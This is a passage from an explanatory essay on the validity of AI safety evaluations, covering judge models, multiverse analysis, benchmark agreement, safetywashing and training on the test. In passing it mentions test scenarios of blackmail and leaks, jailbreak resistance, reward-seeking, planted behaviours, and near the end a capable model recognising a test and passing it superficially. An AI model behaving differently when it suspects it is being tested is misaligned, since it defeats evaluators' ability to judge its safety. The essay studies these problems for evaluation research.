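The correction requires an honest count of the possible comparisons, which grows quickly. Three judges, two cutoffs for "unsafe", two temperatures and a choice between raw and reweighted scores already make 24 versions of one comparison. The problem can arise even if the researcher doesn't try them all or intend to mislead anyone. Somebody who looks at the results, decides that a cutoff of 7 "makes more sense" and runs a single test has still used the results to choose the metric. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this problem the garden of forking paths.

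Researchers can now use AI agents to measure how much analyses of the same data differ. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had agents built on four language models analyze three datasets almost 5,000 times. One dataset, on whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, had earlier gone to 29 teams of human researchers; 20 found significant evidence of bias and 9 did not. The AI analysts all received the same hypothesis and estimand for each dataset, yet they reached opposite conclusions. Their analyses differed in choices such as which other variables to control for and how to calculate the standard error.

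Bertran and colleagues also varied the analysts' instructions. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, when analysts were encouraged to search for support than when they were told the hypothesis was implausible. Merely describing it as plausible had a modest effect by comparison. An AI auditor rejected about a third of all runs as invalid, including more than half of those whose analysts were told to seek support, but the instructions still shifted the conclusions of the runs that passed. An auditor who reads one finished analysis can judge whether it is defensible but can't tell how many others the analyst discarded.

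### When another model does the measuring

When a language model does the measuring, the choice of model can change a study's result. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) repeated two published studies with eight different models in place of the people who had coded the texts. The first was a trial of a reading program with 5,494 young schoolchildren. With human graders, the program improved the children's social studies essays by 0.44 on the study's scale. The results still supported the conclusion that the program worked when any of the eight models did the grading, but the improvement ranged from 0.19 to 0.35.

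In the second study, the choice of model changed the conclusion itself. The original researchers had found that Russian state television mentions the country's officials more often in good economic news than in bad. With the same data and statistical analysis, some of the eight models reproduced this result, but two gave the opposite one.

High accuracy doesn't prevent this. Yang and Wang simulated 10,000 patient records in which a new drug raises the risk of a side effect, with a true effect of 1.0, and had three imaginary annotators read them:

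| Errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses side effects mostly in patients who took the drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses side effects mostly in the other patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator came closest to the truth because its errors were unrelated to the comparison. The other two failed because their errors were related to it, as when a judge makes more errors on one chatbot than on another. In the essay study, a model whose grades had a correlation of 0.65 with the human ones came closest to the human estimate of the program's effect, closer than the model with the highest correlation (0.73).

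*Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) reports a larger test in finance. Seven models from different companies scored 1,946 earnings calls by large American firms on properties such as optimism and exposure to climate risk. The researchers then estimated how each model's scores related to the change in the firm's share price around the call. For climate risk, the coefficients ranged from −0.4 to +0.2, and only Qwen's was statistically significant. Whether a researcher using one of these models reported a significant relationship would therefore have depended on whether they chose Qwen.

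Some of that spread may be chance, since one estimate can be significant and another insignificant even when the difference between them is not significant. For sentiment, all seven models linked a more positive tone to a better market reaction, but the size of the relation differed between models by more than chance would explain. Boustanifar and Mansouri used inexpensive models from 2025, and found that results from newer models differed less, but still substantially.

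A precise definition didn't make the models agree either. When the researchers asked for the share of words that were specific and listed exactly which kinds to count, the average correlation between models was only 0.23, the lowest of all 13 measures. For sentiment, which leaves far more to interpretation, it was 0.85. Averaging all seven models gave a reliable ranking of the calls on 10 of the 13 measures, but reliable score levels on only 5. An average of several judges may therefore rank chatbots reliably but still be unable to show that one of them stays below a 5% limit.

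### Fix the metric, vary it or find a better test

The most direct remedy is preregistration, in which the researcher publishes the hypothesis, the metric and the analysis plan before collecting the data. Yang and Wang recommend also preregistering the language model that does the measuring. For chatbot B, the plan would specify the judge and its exact version, the prompts, the cutoff and the result that would count against the training. It should also include a rule for replacing the judge if its provider withdraws it.

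Preregistration prevents the researcher from choosing a metric by its result, but it doesn't make the chosen metric a good one. If a judge misses dangerous advice that is politely worded, preregistering it won't fix that. It helps to test the judge on a small pilot first and then register the plan for new data. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Making Uncertainty Visible* that preregistration also covers only one analysis path and leaves open what the other reasonable paths would have shown.

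Linde and colleagues recommend multiverse analysis, in which the researcher lists the decisions that could have gone differently, finds defensible alternatives for each, removes combinations that make no sense and runs all the rest. One of their examples is a study that found news outlets cover China more when their country trades more with it. They varied six decisions, including which words mark an article as being about China and which statistical model to use. All 144 resulting estimates were positive, although some of the intervals included zero. The direction of the original finding is therefore fairly safe, but its statistical significance depends on which decisions the researcher makes.

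The earlier test of chatbots A and B under two sets of instructions and two temperatures was a small multiverse. Larger ones can become expensive, especially if a language model has to judge the outputs again for each path. Linde and colleagues therefore suggest running only the most important combinations. But a researcher who wants a robust-looking result could then leave out the variants that undermine it. They advise preregistering the list of combinations as well.

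If 130 of 144 variants of an analysis favor a hypothesis, that doesn't mean the hypothesis is 90% likely to be true, because the variants all use the same data. A shared flaw, such as prompts that no longer resemble real use, can make all 144 give the same wrong answer.

A third remedy is to look for a metric on which the rival hypotheses disagree. Duhem denied that any experiment could prove a theory by eliminating its competitors, since there might always be another that nobody had thought of. Gillies defends the weaker claim that an experiment can decide between two particular theories when one predicts a result and the other predicts its absence. The decision still depends on auxiliary assumptions, but scientists may judge these secure enough. Biot, for example, defended the particle theory of light but gave it up when Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air,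 contrary to the theory. Duhem thought good sense compelled Biot to do so, though logic did not.

Suppose B's flag rate falls from 12% to 4% after the training. B may have learned to avoid harm, or only to refuse certain wordings. Both hypotheses predict a rate near 4% on more prompts in the original style. If the evaluator rewords the requests, the first hypothesis still predicts about 4%, but the second predicts a rate closer to 12%. A faulty judge could distort this result only if it treated the reworded requests differently from the originals, which a small sample of human labels would reveal. In the dispute over emergent abilities, rescoring the same answers with a graded rule similarly helped test competing explanations.

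### Explore, and label the result

Preregistration works only for questions that somebody has thought of. Much of what evaluators need to know about a new system, such as an unfamiliar way of failing, comes from reading its responses without a fixed plan. AISI built a tool for this kind of reading. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tried it on an AI agent that was writing a research paper. The run produced almost 13 million tokens, far more than a person could read closely. Unlike a final score for the paper, the tool's timeline showed that the agent spent most of its effort on operational work and the manuscript, with little sign of a sustained stage of forming hypotheses.

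The timeline showed a single run, and language models had assigned its labels. Pilditch and colleagues warn that the analyst has a great deal of freedom in choosing the judge model, its instructions and the unit of analysis. Their tool takes its list of activity labels in advance and records which judges made each decision. It can also report how well the judges agree, though the researchers stress that agreement does not show the labels are right.

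Exploration misleads readers mainly when evaluators present its findings as predictions. An evaluator who searches ten categories of prompt and finds that B improved most on medical questions might write, "We compared ten categories after seeing the results. The improvement on medical questions was the largest, and we had not predicted it." A p-value calculated as if medical questions had been the only category would be wrong because it does not account for the search.

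The evaluator can then test the finding on new medical prompts, with the judge and cutoff fixed. If the training made no difference to medical answers, a single test at the 5% level has only a 2.5% chance of showing a significant improvement. If new prompts are hard to get, the evaluator can set aside half of the available prompts at the start and explore only the other half. The reserved half works as a fresh test only once, because if the evaluator looks at the result, adjusts the metric and tries again, those prompts have become part of the exploration.

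## Check that the measure tracks what it claims

New prompts and a preregistered metric can confirm that B's score on medical questions improved, but not that the score measures safety. Some claims are easy to check because they concern what Salaudeen and colleagues call a criterion, something an evaluator can observe directly, such as accuracy on the exercises in a linear algebra textbook. Safety and reasoning cannot be observed directly, so nobody can compare a chatbot's score with its true amount of safety.

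The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl addressed this difficulty in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They proposed that researchers set out a theory of how the concept relates to things they can observe, and then test whether the scores behave as the theory predicts. If the scores don't, the test or the theory may be at fault, and this is an instance of Duhem's problem.

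### How physicists learned to trust thermometers

Early physicists had the same difficulty with temperature, as Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each workman marked thermometers by his own standard, according to NYU lecture notes on the book. A shared scale needed fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling of water. But to check that water always boils at the same temperature, physicists already needed a reliable thermometer.

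Even with two fixed points, thermometers disagreed in between. The NYU notes give these readings, in degrees Celsius, for thermometers filled with three liquids:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Evenly spaced marks on a thermometer are accurate only if the liquid expands evenly as temperature rises. Testing that assumption requires knowing the temperature by some other means. The essay *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties* explains one attempt, which was to mix freezing and boiling water in known proportions, so that 99 parts of freezing water and 1 part of boiling water define 1 degree. This works only if water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, which is another assumption about temperature.

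In the 1840s Victor Regnault tested thermometers without knowing the true temperature, by checking whether those of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air at different densities. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature through the theory of heat, without reference to any particular substance, and physicists used the definition to correct the air thermometer. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. The HPS Podcast describes it as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of the inquiry to correct that position.

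Evaluators can copy Regnault's method, but measures that agree on order can still differ on the size of the gaps. All three thermometers in the table put the five temperatures in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1, yet the water thermometer reads 26 when the mercury one reads 50. Two benchmarks can likewise rank models identically even if one shows a small gap between two models and the other shows a large one. Evaluators also have a harder job than Regnault, because AI models change every few months and a word like "safety" may cover several properties.

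The available checks, roughly in order of increasing effort, are to read the items, repeat the measurement, compare the measure with others of the same concept and of different concepts, test whether the score predicts an outside outcome, and test whether it responds to a known change in the system.

### Read the items and repeat the measurement

Reading the items next to the models' answers can expose faults that no statistic explains. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran a reading test called bAbI and instructed models to reply with a single word. But the correct answer to 52 of the 1,000 items is a two-step route, such as "west north". A model that follows the instruction cannot get these items right, and 47 models failed all 52.

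It is nearly as cheap to work out what a system with no ability at all would score. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, did this for R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether records of AI agents at work are unsafe. Its main metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

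F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. o3-mini cleared 97% of the safe records, more than any other model, but scored only 0.702. The average of a model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe ones is a better metric here, because it gives the program 0.5, the same as guessing.

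Repeating the measurement shows how reliable it is, and reliability limits how closely two measures can agree. If their errors are unrelated,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

If two safety tests with reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 measure exactly the same concept, their true correlation is 1, but the expected observed correlation is √(0.7 × 0.6), or about 0.65. An evaluator who observes 0.40 should compare it with 0.65 rather than with 1. Dividing 0.40 by 0.65 gives an estimated true correlation of 0.62. This correction fails if the tests share errors. For example, if the same judge scores both tests and marks down a particular model's answers because of their style, the shared error will raise the observed correlation.

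### Agreement and separation

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske addressed shared errors in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same concept, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with measures of different concepts. Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several concepts with each of several methods, which shows whether agreement between measures comes from the concept or the method.

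Suppose researchers test 50 chatbots for safety and for knowledge, each with multiple-choice questions and in conversations that a judge marks. Two invented sets of results show what to look for:

| Pair of measures | Scores follow the concept | Scores follow the method |
|---|---|---|
| Safety by multiple choice, safety in conversation | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Safety by multiple choice, knowledge by multiple choice | 0.30 | 0.70 |
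| Safety in conversation, knowledge by multiple choice | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In the last column, the multiple-choice safety test mostly measures whatever makes a chatbot good at multiple-choice tests. An evaluator who compared its scores only with scores on the knowledge test might think that safe chatbots know more, and one who compared them only with scores on other multiple-choice safety tests might think the test was valid.

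These checks need many systems. With only chatbots A and B, any two measures rank them either in the same order or in opposite orders. Even seven systems are too few. On their first seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between clearing safe records on R-Judge and refusing or failing harmful tasks on the AgentHarm benchmark, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

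### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Desai and colleagues made the largest comparison of this kind, with 56 benchmarks and 53 models from 31 families. Seventeen benchmarks covered four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 covered seven safety concepts, such as refusal, bias and privacy. They labeled each benchmark with a concept based on its developers' description, then ran up to 1,000 items from each benchmark at temperature 1 without worked examples.

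They then removed eight benchmarks, leaving 48 for the analysis. On four of the eight, the best model led the median model by less than 5% of the possible range, so the ranking meant little. The other four, including bAbI, ranked models differently from an established collection of results, probably because models lost marks for the form of their answers.

Safety benchmarks that claim to measure the same concept often ranked the models differently. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations between benchmarks were close to zero or negative. The average correlation between benchmarks for the same concept was 0.29 lower for safety than for capabilities.

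Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. They agreed well, but two benchmarks for different capabilities agreed as closely on average as two for the same one, apart from summarization. Desai and colleagues checked this on single answers with item response models. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted held-out answers first from one ability per model and then from a separate ability for each benchmark. They measured the improvement in AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect separation of right answers from wrong ones:

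| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| Two safety benchmarks for the same concept | 0.032 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

Separating reasoning from knowledge helped less than separating one reasoning benchmark from another. These results don't support treating a reasoning score and a knowledge score as measures of different abilities.

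The last row covers refusing harmful requests and avoiding needless refusals. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42. A single tendency to refuse could explain this, but an item response model with one ability cannot represent a trait that helps on one benchmark and hurts on the other. The gain of 0.062 therefore shows that the two scores are not interchangeable, but not that they have separate causes.

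How a benchmark scores its answers also affected which models did well. Desai and colleagues took benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and used a regression to predict how strongly two benchmarks correlated based on whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The formats were multiple choice, free answers marked by exact match and free answers marked by a language model. Sharing a format had a coefficient of 0.275, about twice the 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they reduced the formats to two, marked by a language model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

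That second analysis is less convincing than it looks, because the benchmarks with a judge in this comparison appear to be refusal tests. Dividing benchmarks by judge is therefore nearly the same as dividing refusal from capabilities. Two other results avoid this problem. In one, a multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with other refusal tests. In the other, which compared bias benchmarks, the same benchmark's scores for race and gender agreed far more closely than different benchmarks' scores for either one, with a difference of 0.72 in average correlation.

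### What BBQ accuracy measures

BBQ, a well-known test of bias, includes questions such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The options are John, Maria and "not answerable", which is correct. A model may choose John because of a stereotype, or because it failed to detect that the text doesn't contain the answer. BBQ has separate scores for accuracy and bias, and developers usually publish the accuracy score.

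Desai and colleagues compared how closely BBQ accuracy tracks reasoning benchmarks and other bias benchmarks. Its average correlation with the reasoning benchmarks, ignoring sign, was 0.15 higher than with the other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report with a new model, so their reports may contain no good evidence about bias. The researchers expected no such problem with OR-Bench, a test of needless refusals, and the same method showed that it correlated much more strongly with other such tests than with any capability.

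The results do not depend on old models. When the researchers split the models into those released before October 2024 and those released later, eight of the nine main results held in both groups. The ninth, the OR-Bench comparison, kept its direction but was too uncertain in these smaller groups to count as holding. All nine held when the researchers used a different judge on the four benchmarks where they could replace the default one.

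The interpretation is less certain. Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, which could make reasoning and knowledge look alike even if they are distinct. They suggest subtracting it in future work. Their item-level analysis also assumes that each benchmark measures a single property, but a safety concept may have parts that need not correlate. Two good bias tests could disagree because one covers insults and the other covers hiring decisions. Low agreement is therefore a reason to reread the definitions and items, but it does not prove that a benchmark is bad.

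### Safety scores that follow general capability

A safety score can also rise because a model has become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how often this happens. They took 12 capability benchmarks, put the scores on a common scale and found the weighted sum on which 26 chat models differed most (the first principal component). This sum accounted for about 71% of the variance and served as each model's capability score. They then correlated the models' capability ranks with their ranks on safety benchmarks, where a higher score means safer:

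| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, questions with enough information | Bias | 0.77 |
| BBQ, questions without enough information | Bias | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

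For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA are nearly capability tests. A company could train a larger model, report higher scores on both and call the result progress on safety, a practice the researchers call safetywashing. The two halves of BBQ correlate with capability in opposite directions, so an average over both can hide a decline on the half that better isolates bias.

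The choice of metric can change the result even when the model's answers stay the same. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. On MMLU, calibration had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy when measured by the Brier score, but only 0.20 when measured by the typical gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so it suits comparing calibration methods on one model but is misleading for comparing the calibration of different models.

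A high correlation with capability does not prove that a benchmark measures only capability. The companies with the strongest models may also do the most safety training, which would also produce a high correlation. A low correlation does not make a benchmark good either, as Ren and colleagues point out, since a test that measures nothing would also have a low one.

Later studies suggest that the relation varies with the kind of safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' inclination toward unsafe actions in areas such as cybersecurity, found that this inclination was largely unrelated to general capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet both ranked high on a popular chatbot leaderboard, but Gemini had one of the highest rates of unsafe choices, while Claude's rate was much lower than that of most comparable models.

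Wang and colleagues measured capability as the average of a model's MMLU and GPQA scores. This average correlated at +0.60 with success in simulated customer service. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models, but −0.16 after they enlarged the group to 40. Its correlation with resistance to jailbreaks rose from +0.08 to +0.34 when they added models. These changes could be due to chance, so a safety benchmark's relation to capability needs rechecking as new models appear.

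They also found that, after adjustment for capability, AgentHarm scores correlated at +0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks on a separate test, though the interval ran from +0.17 to +0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so this is some convergent evidence for a claim about compliance, not about safety in general. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an agent can score well by being incompetent.

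### Separate ability from model size

General capability depends heavily on model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis that appeared in February 2026, therefore argues that statistical models of ability should include size explicitly. It compares three approaches:

| Approach | Assumption about ability | Assumption about error |
|---|---|---|
| Latent factor model | A few unobserved abilities produce the scores, and size has no separate role. | Each score contains some error. |
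| Observational scaling law | The main patterns in the scores are the abilities, and they grow with scale. | The patterns need no separate error term. |
| Structured capabilities model | Size influences the abilities, which then produce the scores. | Each score contains some error. |

The third approach is the thesis's own. In symbols, it is

x = Lf + e, with f = w log n + u

where x is a model's scores after a transformation that stretches the ends of the percentage scale, f is its abilities, n is its number of parameters, and L and w are weights. The terms e and u are whatever the abilities and the size leave unexplained.

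The thesis applies all three to 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks. In an ordinary latent factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and it partly followed model size. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The thesis concludes that the dominant "general ability" in earlier studies was largely a stand-in for size. But a version with transformed scores but no size term gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the transformation, rather than the size term, seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

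In the thesis, the structured model predicted the best models' scores on held-out tasks with an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the observational scaling law and 3.56 for model size alone. The structured model did better than the scaling law on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). The method is a reasonable way to look for distinct abilities, but these results are weak evidence that it finds the right ones. The test also covered only one collection of tasks, none of them about safety, and the method requires parameter counts that leading companies rarely publish.

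### Predict an outside outcome

A score has predictive validity if it forecasts something outside the test that people care about. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) examines whether four popular tests of common sense, including HellaSwag, predict how well 23 models do on eight tasks that call for common sense, such as recognizing sarcasm or working out what a character wrongly believes. It also examines a revised version of each test. Two of the revised versions leave out problematic questions, and the other two reword the questions.

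A strong model will do well on most tasks, so the analysis first predicted performance on each task from model size and from tests unrelated to common sense. It then added the common-sense scores and checked whether predictions improved for a family of models not used to fit them. The improvement was consistent for questions about false beliefs and the plausibility of physical events. It was smaller or depended on the metric for most other tasks, and predictions for sarcasm stayed poor. Tests of social common sense were not clearly better than tests of physical common sense at predicting performance on social tasks.

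The revised tests predicted the outcomes no better than the originals did. Removing or rewording questions can make a test a more accurate measure of performance on its own questions, but does not by itself make it more relevant to anything else. Some of the outcomes were short tests, one with only 31 items, and their low reliability may have hidden real relationships. Gevers and Daelemans also used other tests as outcomes, rather than real-world events.

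*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing real use. In the study, 1,298 people read medical scenarios, identified possible conditions and decided what to do. Working alone, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using other sources of their choice. These failures came partly from what users left out of their questions and what they overlooked in the answers, and the models' scores on medical exam questions did not predict them. The users were imagining an illness and might have been more careful with a real one. Even so, a company that wants to know whether chatbot A gives safe medical advice should test it with people as well as with prompts.

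### Plant a known difference

The most demanding check is to change a system in a known way and see whether the score changes too. This comes closest to having a true value to compare the score against, because the researchers made the change themselves.

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to a Norwegian safety test with eight scenarios and no labeled answers. One language model plays the user and another judges the conversation. The paper compares ordinary models with versions of similar capability that were altered internally to remove their tendency to refuse. With reasonably capable models as user and judge, a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model scored as safer than a run of the altered one between 89% and 100% of the time. If the test could not tell them apart, the figure would be 50%.

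The team checked two further requirements. The model under test explained more of the variation in scores than either the simulated user or the judge. Scores also became stable when averaged over repeated runs. For ordinary models, a single run differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points out of 100, while an average of nine runs differed by 0.9.

This shows that the test responds to the model and not just to noise, but Gautam and colleagues stress that it does not show that the score reflects safety in Norwegian public services. The contrast was also extreme. A test that detects when refusal has disappeared may still fail to distinguish two ordinary chatbots like A and B.

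Researchers can also test whether a measure identifies the right property by training different models to have different properties. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) checks a method for identifying whose approval a model seeks. It trains several models to please different authorities and applies the method to each. If the method indicated that every model sought the approval of the program that grades its work, despite their different training, the method would be at fault.

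An easier version of this check uses instructions instead of training. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) gives one model five sets of instructions that should place it at known positions on a scale, then checks whether the judges reproduce that order. Agreement among the judges isn't enough, because it could come from a shared bias.

A model in which researchers have planted a property may not resemble one that acquired it naturally. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that such a model should reliably show the planted behavior and otherwise stay as capable as the original. It also considers whether the model's written reasoning and internal activity still look natural. It surveyed earlier studies and found that they routinely reported the planted behavior but seldom these other properties. If the training also made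 the model clumsy or strange, a measure might detect those side effects instead of the planted behavior, and so miss the same behavior in an ordinary model.

### When a test has helped to choose the model

All this evidence can become weak once a developer uses the test to build the model. In the mildest case, the developer uses the test only to choose between versions. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of chatbot A, each with a true unsafe rate of 8%, tests each on 100 prompts and releases the one with the fewest unsafe answers. If the results are independent, the winner will have about 3.4 unsafe answers on average. The metric may be valid, but the winner's low score is due to luck, and its unsafe rate on new prompts will be about 8%. Testing the winner on new prompts removes this error.

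Training on the test does more lasting damage. Suppose 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe models pass a test. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is safe by 4.5. But if the developer keeps adjusting every model until it passes, a pass leaves those odds unchanged and is no evidence of safety. Some of the adjusted models may have become safe. Others may have learned to avoid unsafe answers only in the situations that the test contains, and a sufficiently capable model might learn to recognize the test. Nobody can tell these cases apart from the score alone. Salaudeen and colleagues compare such training to teaching to the test in schools.

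New prompts help less here than with selection, because a model that has learned only to refuse certain wordings will also pass new prompts in the same style. Independent evidence has to come from a test that could catch a different kind of failure. Such tests include long conversations, realistic work with tools, and probing by experts who change their approach after every refusal. If the developer then retrains A until it passes these tests too, the tests also stop providing independent evidence, though more slowly, because a changing opponent's habits are harder to learn than a fixed list of prompts.

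Developers have to use some tests during training to learn what to fix. They can keep other tests away from the people who train the model and run them rarely, ideally only when the model is otherwise ready for release. But if the model fails a release test, the developer will want to fix the model and run the test again, and the fix then depends on the test result. Evaluators should therefore state for each test whether the developer used it in training, used it to choose between versions, or did not use it before the final evaluation, and how many times the developer saw the results.
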